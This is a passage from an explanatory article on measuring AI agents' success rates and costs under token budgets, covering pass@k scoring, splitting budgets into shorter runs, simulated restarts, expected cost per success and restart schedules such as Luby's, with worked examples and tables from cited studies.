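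The gains without feedback need more careful interpretation because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the agent never learned which one. For example, a run that submits a wrong answer, then the right one, then another wrong one counts as a success, but a user who took the first or last answer would have got a wrong one.

Success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The paper reports that rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, since models that found a correct solution kept it. This can be true only when the last submission is credited, because crediting only the first would remove the entire 12.7-point gain.

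Scoring the last submission is natural when the user acts on the agent's final answer. If the user can test every submission, it is reasonable to give credit when any of them is correct. Some cases fall between these two. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the difference between the two scores on some benchmarks.

### One long run or several short ones

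If the total budget is fixed, each extra attempt shortens the others. In the ten-run example, the success rates were 10% at 1 million tokens, 30% at 2 million, 40% at 5 million and 50% at 10 million. A user with 10 million tokens in total could divide them in several ways:

| Division of 10 million tokens | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 attempts of 1 million | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% |
| 5 attempts of 2 million | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% |
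| 2 attempts of 5 million | 1 − 0.6² = 64% |
| 1 attempt of 10 million | 50% |

Five short attempts do far better than one long one because this agent often succeeds early or not at all. Very short attempts do worse, since most end before the agent can finish. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent works the same way under a smaller cap.

The calculation also treats the observed rates as exact. Of all possible groups of five among the ten runs, 92% contain at least one success, compared with the calculated 83%, and ten runs are too few for either figure to be precise. Five short attempts do better than the long one if each has more than a 13% chance of success. If the true rate at 2 million tokens were 10%, at least one of the five would succeed only 41% of the time.

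McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison with their recorded runs. For each benchmark, they compared one run that used the full token cap with ten runs that each used a tenth of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, this meant comparing one run of 5 million tokens and ten runs of 500,000.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
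| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

Splitting the budget helps most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent first has to find its way around a large program, and each of ten runs has to repeat this work. Splitting the budget into ten runs helps there only when each run has well over 2 million tokens. Newer models also tend to gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the twelve problems are too few for firm conclusions.

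McFadyen and colleagues pooled their runs in a way that makes the exact figures hard to interpret. To get ten runs per task, they combined five with correctness feedback and five without it. They justify this by noting that the agent makes its first submission before it receives any feedback. However, they count a task as solved at the first *correct* submission, which may come much later and be partly due to the feedback. The 41.7% and 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam therefore combine results from two different conditions, and feedback made a large difference on that benchmark.

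The general pattern probably holds. In the runs without feedback, the comparison came out the same whether a run was scored on its first submission, its last or any of them. This check had only five runs per task, which is too few to estimate pass@10 with the usual formula.

### Agents against single calls

A user can also divide the money among single calls to a model, without any agent. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested this on 216 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The models wrote programs, and the site's judging system decided whether to accept them. Dong and Shigida compared three ways to spend 2 dollars on a problem:

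- repeated single calls, each of which produced a complete solution without seeing the others
- three agent runs with a third of the money each
- one agent run with all of the money

Single calls solved more problems than either agent arrangement at every level of spending and difficulty and with every model, even though the agents could write programs, run them and correct their mistakes. Single calls also did better when the number of model calls was equal. The agents' software reused cached text to reduce costs, so the cost of rereading long histories doesn't fully explain the gap.

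This result doesn't apply to every kind of work. A competition problem fits into one prompt, and its solution fits into one answer. An agent that repairs a large program has to look through files before it can start, which a single call can't do. The experiment also favored single calls because each one produced a program for the official judge, while a full agent run seems to have submitted only one. Repeated calls therefore got many more official verdicts for the same money. A real competition would not allow unlimited submissions without penalty.

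Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing among methods when the budget is fixed. If a method costs c dollars per try and succeeds with probability p, a budget of B dollars pays for B/c tries, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^(B/c). The best method is the one that makes this probability smallest, which is the one with the largest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

The success rate within a fixed budget can rank methods differently from the cost per success. Suppose one method costs 1 dollar per try and succeeds 10% of the time, and another costs 10 dollars per try and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheap method costs 10 dollars per success and the expensive one about 11. But with a budget of 10 dollars, ten cheap tries succeed at least once 65% of the time, while one expensive try succeeds 90% of the time. The cheap method sometimes produces two or three successes on the same problem,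 and only the first is useful.

The same rule can set the cap for an agent. If each attempt in the ten runs uses its full cap, the value is highest at 2 million tokens, at 0.18 per million compared with 0.07 at 10 million. Dong and Shigida also found in their own experiment that the best spending limit per agent run was finite, so beyond some point it was better to start again than to continue. The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that the budget is large enough that whatever remains after the last full attempt doesn't matter.

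### Recognising the success

A high pass@k benefits a user only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose the agent in the ten-run example makes five attempts of 2 million tokens, each producing an answer, and the user can't tell which answers are correct. Picking one at random gives a 30% chance of a correct answer. The single run of 10 million tokens gives a 50% chance, so it is the better choice when the answers can't be checked.

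Some tasks come with a good enough way to check whether an attempt succeeded. A mathematician can run a proof checker on any number of attempted proofs, so failed attempts waste only money. An agent looking for a security hole can see whether its attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback realistic where such outside checks already exist, as with running code, formal proofs and results that a tool can confirm. They consider it less realistic for open-ended expert questions, because a user who could grade every answer might not need the agent.

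Tests for ordinary software fall in between. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified grade solutions with tests written for the known fix, which a user with a new bug doesn't have. The user may have older tests that catch some wrong solutions, but other wrong solutions will pass them. Pass@k on the benchmark is therefore an upper limit on what the user can achieve by making k attempts and picking one.

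In business tasks, a failed attempt can also do damage. Li and colleagues reset the database before each of the 20 attempts, which a company can't do after an agent has refunded the wrong order. They found that many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so the user would have seen no sign that anything was wrong. For such work, pass@1 and pass^k are more informative than pass@20.

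Even a fairly accurate check becomes more likely to accept at least one wrong answer as the number of answers grows. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability f, it accepts at least one of N independent wrong answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader model with two stronger ones and found one wrong acceptance among 2,186 incorrect answers, or about 0.05%. The runs in this sample contained about ten submissions each, so ten runs produce roughly a hundred submissions per question. At that error rate, the grader would wrongly mark up to about 5% of the unsolved questions as solved, too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

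The HealthBench result is more doubtful. The grader's errors were close to zero on average, but their standard deviation was 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average score. But pass@10 depends on whether the best of many scores reaches 0.38, and the best score is more likely to belong to an answer that the grader scored too high. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserves 0.20 has about a 23% chance of scoring 0.38 or more. If ten runs each submit such an answer, the chance that at least one reaches 0.38 is about 92%. The actual errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but part of the rise from 50.1% to 78.4% may still come from grader error.

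## What do simulated restarts calculate?

A user who can recognise a success can restart the agent from scratch after each failure until a run succeeds. The total resources used by all the runs, including the failures, then matter. Simulated restarts estimate this total from runs that an evaluator has already recorded.

Suppose agent X uses 1 million tokens per run and succeeds 20% of the time, while agent Y uses 8 million and succeeds 80% of the time. X's success curve stays at 20% from 1 million tokens on, and Y's jumps from zero to 80% at 8 million. The curves don't show which agent uses fewer tokens if it is rerun until it succeeds. Comparing the tokens each run took to reach the target doesn't show this either, because failed runs never reach it, and the successful runs alone make X look eight times as efficient as Y.

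With restarts, X needs an average of five runs, or 5 million tokens, per success. Y needs 1.25 runs, or 10 million tokens, which is twice as many. X is also slightly ahead at a budget of 8 million tokens, where eight runs of X include a success 83% of the time and one run of Y succeeds 80% of the time. Hansen and colleagues use simulated restarts in COCO to compare algorithms with very different success rates on a single scale.

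### Drawing runs until one succeeds

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one of the recorded runs at random, giving each the same chance.
2. If the run failed, note everything it used, put it back and pick again.
3. If the run succeeded, add its cost to target to the costs of the failures and stop. The sum is one simulated cost.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least a hundred times, and plot the share of simulated costs that lie within each budget.

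From the ten runs, the first pick might be run F, which failed after 10 million tokens. The second might be run I, where the agent gave up after 3 million, and the third run D, which succeeded after 4 million. This simulated sequence uses 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 million tokens. The next repetition might pick the successful run B first and use only 2 million. Each failed run goes back into the pool and can be picked again, so a simulated sequence can contain any number of failures.

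COCO reduces the random variation by using each recorded run in turn as the first pick. With ten runs and 1,000 repetitions, each run would be picked first exactly 100 times. More repetitions make the curve smoother but add no information about the agent, which still made only ten runs.

For such a small example, the curve can also be calculated exactly. Let G(b) be the chance that the simulated cost is at most b million tokens. The first pick may succeed within the budget, which has probability F(b). With probability 0.2 it is a run that gave up, which leaves b − 3 million for further tries. With probability 0.3 it is a run that failed at the cap, which leaves b − 10 million. Therefore

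G(b) = F(b) + 0.2 × G(b − 3) + 0.3 × G(b − 10)

where G is zero if no budget is left.

| Budget (million tokens) | One run | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 46% |
| 7 | 50% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 62% |
| 20 | not observed | 85% |
| 30 | not observed | 94% |

At 10 million tokens, the difference between 50% and 62% comes entirely from runs I and J, in which the agent gave up after 3 million tokens. The simulation picks one of these two runs a fifth of the time, and the remaining 7 million tokens are then enough for a success 58% of the time, which adds 12 points. Runs F, G and H leave no tokens for another try. If every failure had lasted until the cap, the two columns would be identical up to 10 million tokens.

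The restart curve can continue past the 10-million-token cap because it describes several runs, each within the cap. Its value at 20 million tokens does not estimate the success rate of a single run of that length. The curve approaches 100% for any agent with at least one recorded success, so the useful information is how quickly it rises.

### The expected cost to success

The average of the simulated costs has a simple formula. Let p be the success rate, S the mean cost of a successful run and U the mean cost of a failed one. If the first run succeeds, the user pays S on average. If it fails, the user has paid U and is back at the start, facing the same expected cost E again:

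E = p × S + (1 − p) × (U + E)

Solving for E gives

E = S + ((1 − p) / p) × U

The factor (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success. It is 1 for an agent that succeeds half of the time and 9 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. In the ten runs, the successful runs used 3.2 million tokens on average and the failed runs used 7.2 million, so E is 3.2 + 1 × 7.2 = 10.4 million.

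Dividing all the tokens spent by the number of successes gives the same result, 52 million / 5 = 10.4 million. With s successes in n runs, there are (n − s)/s failures per success, so the second term of the formula equals the tokens spent on failures divided by s. Hansen and colleagues call this ratio of total tokens to successes the average runtime, or aRT. AISI and Irregular also use tokens per success to choose a budget.

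The restarted agent needs an average of 10.4 million tokens to succeed, but with a budget of that size it still fails 38% of the time. Half of the simulations succeed within 7 million tokens, but a few long series of failures raise the average.

An agent doesn't lower its expected token use per success by restarting itself. Suppose one agent makes a single try, which uses 1 million tokens and succeeds 10% of the time. A second agent is the same except that its software makes up to ten such tries, stopping at the first success. The second agent succeeds in 65% of its runs and uses 6.5 million tokens per run on average. Both agents therefore use an expected 10 million tokens per success. Hansen and colleagues note in their paper on the COCO platform that, in general, independent restarts raise the success rate but the additional successes require more computation, so the assessment hardly changes.

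The measure is undefined if no run succeeded, because the simulated procedure would never stop. A small number of successes also provides little evidence. According to Hansen and colleagues, even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the usual 5% level.

### The same quantity in dollars and joules

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from the success rate R and the expected cost C of one attempt, whether it succeeds or fails. The expected number of independent attempts up to the first success is 1/R, so the expected cost of a correct solution is

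cost-of-pass = C / R

The ten runs use an average of 5.2 million tokens, and dividing this by the success rate of 0.5 again gives 10.4 million. The two formulas agree because C equals p × S + (1 − p) × U, and dividing this by p gives E. Erol and colleagues measure cost in dollars, including charges for both tokens and outside services.

They calculate the figure separately for each problem, take either that or the fee of a human expert, whichever is lower, and average over problems. They assume the expert is almost always right. On two-digit addition, this average was about 400 times higher for OpenAI's o1 than for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average was $15.33 per problem for the small model and $2.03 for o3-mini. The expert's fee probably makes up most of the small model's average. These models date from 2024 and early 2025,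 so the prices are out of date, but the comparison shows why the cost of one attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a solution.

Erol and colleagues set a model's cost-of-pass to infinity if all its recorded attempts at a problem fail. That is correct only if the true success rate is zero, which the failures alone can't establish. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a finite expected cost, but it fails ten times in a row 35% of the time.

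In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same division to electricity. They ran an agent on 30 tasks, interrupted each run late with a tool error, and compared several ways of recovering. The agent could restart the task, continue with a notice of the error, or return to the start of the interrupted turn.

| Recovery | Correct runs | Mean energy per run (joules) | Energy per correct run (joules) |
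|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 28 of 30 | 1,711 | 1,833 |
| Continue | 24 of 30 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
| Repeat the interrupted turn | 27 of 30 | 1,295 | 1,439 |

Continuing uses the least energy per run, but repeating the turn uses slightly less per correct run. If continuing had led to 26 correct runs instead of 24 at the same energy, it would have used 1,394 joules per correct run, the lowest of any method. Each task contributed only one run per method, so these figures are averages over a mixture of tasks. They don't give the expected energy of retrying one particular task, which could be far higher if the agent almost never solves it.

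### Choosing when to restart

So far, a simulated restart happens only when a recorded run ends. A user could also stop every run at a chosen cut-off L and start again. If X is a run's cost to target and the agent never gives up, the expected cost to success becomes

E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L)

The numerator is the mean number of tokens a run uses before it succeeds or reaches L, whichever comes first, and the denominator is the chance that it succeeds by L. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a language model's search for steel-rolling programs. If an agent sometimes gives up, the numerator has to include the tokens used in the runs it gave up on, so runs I and J count as 3 million tokens at any larger cut-off.

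| Cut-off (million tokens) | Tokens used by ten runs (million) | Successes | Expected cost to success (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 31 | 4 | 7.75 |
| 7 | 43 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 52 | 5 | 10.4 |

The cut-off of 2 million tokens, which used the fewest tokens per success among the caps compared earlier, also uses fewer per success than cut-offs of 4 or 7 million. Only cut-offs at which a run succeeded need checking, since raising L from 2 to 3 million makes failed runs use more tokens without adding a success. The restart curve also rises, from 62% to the 83% already calculated for five attempts of 2 million tokens.

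Ten runs are too few to determine the best cut-off reliably. If run C had needed 3 million tokens instead of 2 million, a cut-off of 2 million would require 9.5 million tokens per success, and the best cut-off would be 4 million, which would require 8 million tokens per success.

The best cut-off also depends on how many tokens it takes to start a run. Suppose each fresh start required an extra 3 million tokens, perhaps to read a large program, and the cut-off applied only to the work after that. The expected total would be 16.3 million tokens with a cut-off of 2 million, 15.25 million with 4 million and 14.6 million with 7 million. Longer runs are better in this case because each is more likely to succeed, so fewer starts are needed on average.

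Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, used the same calculation on a much larger scale. They ran ProbSAT, a search algorithm for logic puzzles, 300 times on each of 1,632 puzzles. Restarting at the best cut-off for each puzzle would have made ProbSAT 1.39 times as fast on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the same runs to choose the cut-off and to measure the benefit. When they used machine learning to predict a cut-off for new puzzles, ProbSAT sped up by a factor of only 1.06 on average, though by more than 1.21 on hard puzzles.

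### When does restarting help?

Restarting after t tokens saves tokens if a run that hasn't succeeded by then would need more tokens from that point, on average, than a fresh run would need to succeed. Three examples illustrate this, each with a different distribution of the number of tokens needed to succeed.

- If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 million tokens, a fresh run needs 5 million on average. A run that has already used 5 million needs only 2.5 million more, so restarting is harmful.
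- If the cost is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 million, an unfinished run always needs another 5 million on average. Restarting makes no difference, unless starting a run has a cost of its own.
- If nine runs in ten need 1 million tokens and the tenth needs 91 million, a fresh run needs 10 million on average. A run that hasn't succeeded after 1 million needs 90 million more. Cutting every run off at 1 million reduces the expected cost to 1.1 million.

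The last pattern is an extreme case of a *heavy tail*, in which very long runs are more common than under an exponential distribution. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, works out which standard distributions favour restarts. The Pareto distribution does. The Weibull distribution does if an unfinished run's chance of immediate success falls over time, but if that chance rises, restarts are always harmful.

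Lorenz also gives a quick test: restarting helps if the median run length is less than half the mean. A run cut off at the median succeeds half of the time, so the user needs two tries on average, each no longer than the median. The expected total length is therefore at most twice the median. If the median and mean are known, the test gives no false positives, but it can miss cases in which restarting helps.

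An agent that sometimes gets permanently stuck has an infinite mean cost to target, so restarting always helps if the agent sometimes succeeds. The ten runs fit this description because the agent gave up in two of them. They don't show whether cutting off an agent that is working normally would help.

A badly chosen cut-off can add more tokens to the expected total than a good one would save. If the number of tokens needed for success has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, restarting with a well-chosen cut-off always helps in theory. However, Lorenz finds that the gain is marginal when the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is below about 0.8. At 0.7, with a median of 1 million tokens, a run needs 1.28 million on average to succeed. Restarting every run that hasn't succeeded by 0.41 million tokens, when 10% have, would raise the expected total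 to about 4 million.

Failed runs of coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones, which suggests that stopping long runs should save tokens. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with four models. A rule based only on the number of steps, set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, saved 10% to 12% of the tokens. Tokens per success therefore fell by roughly 5% to 7%, but the tasks whose runs were stopped remained unsolved.

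Retrying the stopped runs helped less. A small model monitored each run and raised an alarm when it predicted failure, and the agent then restarted from scratch. Across three models and two alarm settings, these restarts raised the success rate by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points and used 7% to 18% more tokens than single runs without the alarm. These figures imply that tokens per success rose by 4% to 18%. This is probably because alarms often occur on hard tasks, and the new run faces the same task. When the agent could reuse the program edits from the stopped run, the largest gain was 5.2 points, for 44% more tokens, but such a retry is no longer an independent restart.

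The effect of a restart also depends on its timing. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a rule that restarted agents at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points. Restarting at points chosen from measured chances of success raised it from 44% to 57%, but this calculation assumes that nobody restarts a run that would have succeeded. In the energy experiment, Panigrahy and colleagues found that restarting used 22% less energy per correct run than continuing after an early interruption, while continuing used 24% less than restarting after a late one. Late in a run, little work is left, so restarting repeats more work than it saves.

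### A schedule for an unknown distribution

Someone facing a new task has no recorded runs from which to calculate a cut-off. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule of run lengths that doesn't require any:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Run lengths are multiples of a unit that the user chooses. To extend the schedule, the user repeats all the runs so far, then adds one twice as long as the longest. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length takes up 8 units in total, so whichever length suits the task best gets a quarter of the budget. Each doubling of the longest run adds just one more length to share the budget, so the penalty for not knowing the best cut-off grows only logarithmically.

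If restarting at the best fixed cut-off takes ℓ steps on average to succeed, the schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ steps on average. Siboni and colleagues note that no schedule that works for every distribution can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

With a unit of 1 million tokens, the schedule would need about 7.9 million tokens per success in the ten-run example. That is 25% more than is needed with the best cut-off, 2 million tokens, but less than the 10.4 million needed when every run continues to its recorded end. Runs longer than 8 million tokens hardly affect the result, because the first 15 runs include a success 98% of the time.

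The guarantee compares the schedule with the best fixed cut-off and doesn't ensure that the schedule beats an agent that never restarts. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that always takes the same time. If that time is 8 units, the schedule wastes 24 units on shorter runs before its first run of length 8, so it takes four times as long as a single uninterrupted run. The same paper describes a later strategy whose expected time is at most a constant times the geometric mean of the running times. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so this strategy's expected time is also at most a constant times that of the original algorithm.

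The guarantee also depends on time being discrete. According to *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023), no universal schedule of this kind exists for continuous time. Tokens are discrete, but a schedule that began with runs of one token would waste many starts, so the user still needs a rough idea of the shortest run in which the agent could succeed.

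## When do simulated restarts misdescribe an agent?

The ten runs in the example were all on one task, so each simulated restart used another run on the same task. Many benchmarks have only one run per task. If that run fails, the simulation can only continue with a run on a different task, as if all tasks were equally hard.

COCO does this by design. According to Hansen and colleagues, it runs an algorithm once on each problem, but the problems come in groups of about 15 *instances*, which are versions of one mathematical function with, for example, the lowest point moved. If an algorithm works the same way wherever it searches, moving the lowest point has the same effect as moving the starting point, so runs on 15 instances are much like 15 runs on a single problem. When the algorithm fails on one instance, the simulation draws other instances of the same function until it finds one that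 the algorithm solved.

Hansen and colleagues state that simulated restarts rely on the budget needed to reach the target having the same distribution on every instance. If it doesn't, they still consider simulated restarts a reasonable performance measure, but harder to interpret. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025), which plans how to divide a budget among several optimisation algorithms, relies on the same assumption when it treats 500 instances of each function as independent restarts. The tasks in an agent benchmark aren't designed to be equally hard, so the assumption usually fails there.

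### Pooling an easy task and a hard one

Suppose an agent succeeds on one task with probability 0.9 per attempt and on another with probability 0.1. A pool with equal numbers of runs from both tasks has a success rate of 50%, so simulated restarts drawn from it take an average of 2 attempts to reach the first success. The agent actually needs an average of 1.1 attempts on the easy task and 10 on the hard one, or 5.6 across the two.

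| Attempts allowed | Success predicted from the pool | True average over the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

The prediction is correct for one attempt but wrong for more than one, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. After one failure, the task is the hard one with probability 0.9, so the next attempt succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). After two failures, the chance of success is 11%. The simulation keeps this chance at 50% because it draws the next run from both tasks equally. The same kind of mixture produced the misleading restart cutoff that Hoos and Stützle found when they averaged over 100 puzzles.

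If all attempts use the same number of tokens, pooling can only make restarts look better than they are. It can make them look worse if attempts on the hard task use far fewer tokens. Suppose an attempt uses 10 million tokens on the easy task and 0.1 million on the hard one. Pooling then gives an estimate of 10.1 million tokens per success, while the true average over the two tasks is 6.1 million.

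*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* includes enough repeated runs to measure the error on real tasks. An agent using Qwen3.6-27B made eight runs on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 68% of the runs succeeded. Pooling the runs predicts that five attempts would solve 99.7% of tasks. But the agent solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none, so even eight attempts solved only 81% of tasks. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, 34% of runs succeeded. Pooling predicts that five attempts would solve 87% of tasks, but eight attempts solved only 57%.

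The pooled figure measures how many attempts an agent needs per success if it moves to a new, randomly chosen task each time. In this sense, Epoch's official Erdős run cost about $10,000 per solved conjecture. That figure doesn't measure what it would cost to solve one particular conjecture by trying it repeatedly.

Running each task just twice would expose the problem. In the two-task example, two runs on the same task have different outcomes 18% of the time. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the two runs would differ half the time.

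After calculating each task separately, one must still choose how to average the results. The hard task accounts for 5 of the 5.6 attempts in the ordinary average. Hansen and colleagues consider an ordinary average meaningful only when the instances are similar, because one much harder instance would otherwise dominate it. For dissimilar functions, they suggest averaging the logarithms, which gives 3.3 attempts in this example. This average summarizes typical difficulty more fairly, but a user who has to pay for both tasks still needs the ordinary one.

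### Many targets in one long run

Even a long run with many milestones is only one sample of what the agent does from a fresh start. Suppose a single run of the simulated cyberattack The Last Ones reaches 20 of the 32 milestones and then gets stuck. The restart simulation never restarts for any of the first 20 milestones, because the only recorded run reached them, and it never ends for the other 12, because there is no successful run to draw.

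With five runs, the simulation has some data to draw from, but results for different milestones within a run are still dependent, as they are for different targets in COCO.

### Caps and stopping rules

In the ten-run example, the evaluator stopped runs F, G and H at 10 million tokens. The simulation discards any progress they had made and starts again. Its estimate of 10.4 million tokens per success is correct for a user who applies the same cap. For a user who lets the agent continue, the estimate can be far too high or too low, depending on what those three runs would have done.

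| Runs F, G and H without the cap | True expected cost to success (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| succeed after 11, 12 and 13 million | 7.3 |
| give up after 15 million each | 13.4 |
| give up after 50 million each | 34.4 |

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that simulated restarts reflect the original algorithm if its own stopping rule ended every run, but may not if the evaluator imposed a maximum budget for the benchmark. When fewer than half of the runs succeed, the result is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond that budget, probably because most simulated sequences then begin by discarding an unfinished run that might have succeeded soon after.

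A cap does no harm if restarting a run loses no progress. Pure random search, one of COCO's examples, tries points without using the results of earlier ones, so a fresh start is as good as continuing. An agent that has used 10 million tokens reading and editing a program would lose that work if it restarted.

The estimate also depends on the agent's own stopping rule. If the agent had given up in runs I and J after 1 million tokens instead of 3 million, the expected number of tokens to success would be 9.6 million. If it had given up after 9 million, it would be 12.8 million. The success curve is the same in all three cases.

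Hansen and colleagues reply that deciding when to stop is part of the algorithm, so a measure should reward stopping hopeless runs early. The only tuning they recommend before a benchmark is to check that the stopping conditions suit the problems. In their experience, ordinary numerical software often stops too early by default, and evolutionary software too late. Their reply holds for agents if users will get the same stopping rule, but not if the rule exists only in the evaluator's software, as in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, where a rule ended a run after repeated equivalent answers.

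A more direct solution is to build restarts into the agent and record what happens. Hansen and colleagues encourage this, especially for algorithms that stop early on their own, and recommend repeating the experiment with growing budgets, such as 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 evaluations per variable. They also say that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget that any of them received. If one agent had 10 million tokens per task and another had 50 million, a comparison at 30 million would use simulated results for the first agent and measured results for the second.

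### No successes, or only a few

If every run fails, simulated restarts can't estimate the budget needed for a success, but the failures still limit how high the true success rate is likely to be. After 5 runs with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per run is 45%, the value of p for which (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Matching number of attempts per success |
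|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 15 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 30 | 10% | 10.5 |

After five failures, the agent may need as few as 2.2 attempts per success, or it may never succeed. Hansen and colleagues keep a problem with no successes in the denominator of the curve, so the curve levels off below 100%. They suggest running the algorithm for longer if its runtime on that problem is needed.

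*Greedy Restart Schedules* instead enters a penalty of 10 million evaluations per variable when there is no success. This makes an average possible, but the average depends on the penalty. Suppose one task takes 5 million tokens in expectation and another has no recorded success. The average is 52.5 million tokens with a penalty of 100 million and 502.5 million with a penalty of 1 billion. Averaging logarithms, as *Greedy Restart Schedules* does for one of its measures, reduces the effect. Converted back to tokens, the averages are 22 and 71 million, which still differ by a factor of about three.

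Leaving out unsolved tasks makes the agent appear to need fewer attempts than it does, especially when there are few runs per task. With five runs per task, the estimate can never exceed five attempts per success, because every task included has at least one success. If an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt, all five runs fail 59% of the time, and the task is left out. The other 41% of the time, the estimate is five attempts or fewer, although the true average is ten. Hansen and colleagues put the lowest success probability that simulated restarts can handle at roughly 2 divided by the number of runs, which is about 13% for 15 runs and 40% for 5.

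A few successes in a small sample are weak evidence that an agent is better than one with none. If one agent succeeds in 4 of 15 runs and another in 0 of 15, the simulation gives the first a finite number of attempts per success and has the second fail forever. But if both agents were equally good, four successes in the 30 runs would all go to the same agent about 10% of the time, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. With five successes against none, the chance is 4%. The estimate for the first agent is also very uncertain, because the 95% interval for its success rate extends from 8% to 55%, or from about 13 attempts per success to fewer than 2.

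### Totals beyond the cap

A simulation can extend the curve to any budget, but it keeps drawing on the same recorded runs. In the ten-run example, one failure followed by a success uses at most 17 million tokens. Any longer sequence therefore contains at least two failures, drawn from the same five failed runs. Two draws pick the same run 20% of the time, three include a repeat 52% of the time, and six always do. If a server fault lengthened run F, the simulation may repeat that fault several times in one sequence.

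Far beyond the cap, the curve depends mostly on the estimated success rate, and small errors in that rate quickly become large errors in the curve. For example, if an agent succeeds in five of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 50%, and at that rate it would fail five times in a row 3% of the time. But its true rate could also be 30%, which would raise that figure to 17%, or 70%, which would lower it to 0.2%.

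### Simulated steel-rolling searches and a real one

Comparing simulated restarts with real ones shows whether the simulation is accurate. Siboni and colleagues did this once, in their study of steel rolling. In each iteration of a run, a language model, almost always Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a program to choose how far and how fast a mill presses a hot slab at each pass. A physics simulator then scored the program on eight jobs. The researchers made 52 runs of 1 to 30 iterations each, or 730 iterations in total. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple program written by hand.

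They then chose several target scores and estimated how many iterations the model would need to reach each one with restarts. The last two columns below use Luby's schedule of run lengths, one with a unit of 5 iterations and the other with a unit of 1. Both are averages over 20,000 simulated campaigns, where a campaign is a whole series of restarted runs.

| Target score | Best fixed cut-off | Iterations needed with that cut-off | Restart every 30 | Luby, unit 5 | Luby, unit 1 |
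|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 35 | 17 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| 45 | 24 | 40.5 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 101.2 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 110.8 | 214.1 |

With a unit of 5, Luby's schedule needs 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cut-off. With a unit of 1, it wastes much of the budget on runs too short to improve a program and needs up to 2.8 times as many.

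Siboni and colleagues used the same runs to choose the best cut-off and to estimate how many iterations an agent restarted at that cut-off needs to succeed, so their estimates are probably too low. The estimates for high targets also rest on few successes. At a target of 50, the best cut-off is 19 iterations and the estimated total is 76, which implies that at most a quarter of the runs succeeded by the cut-off.

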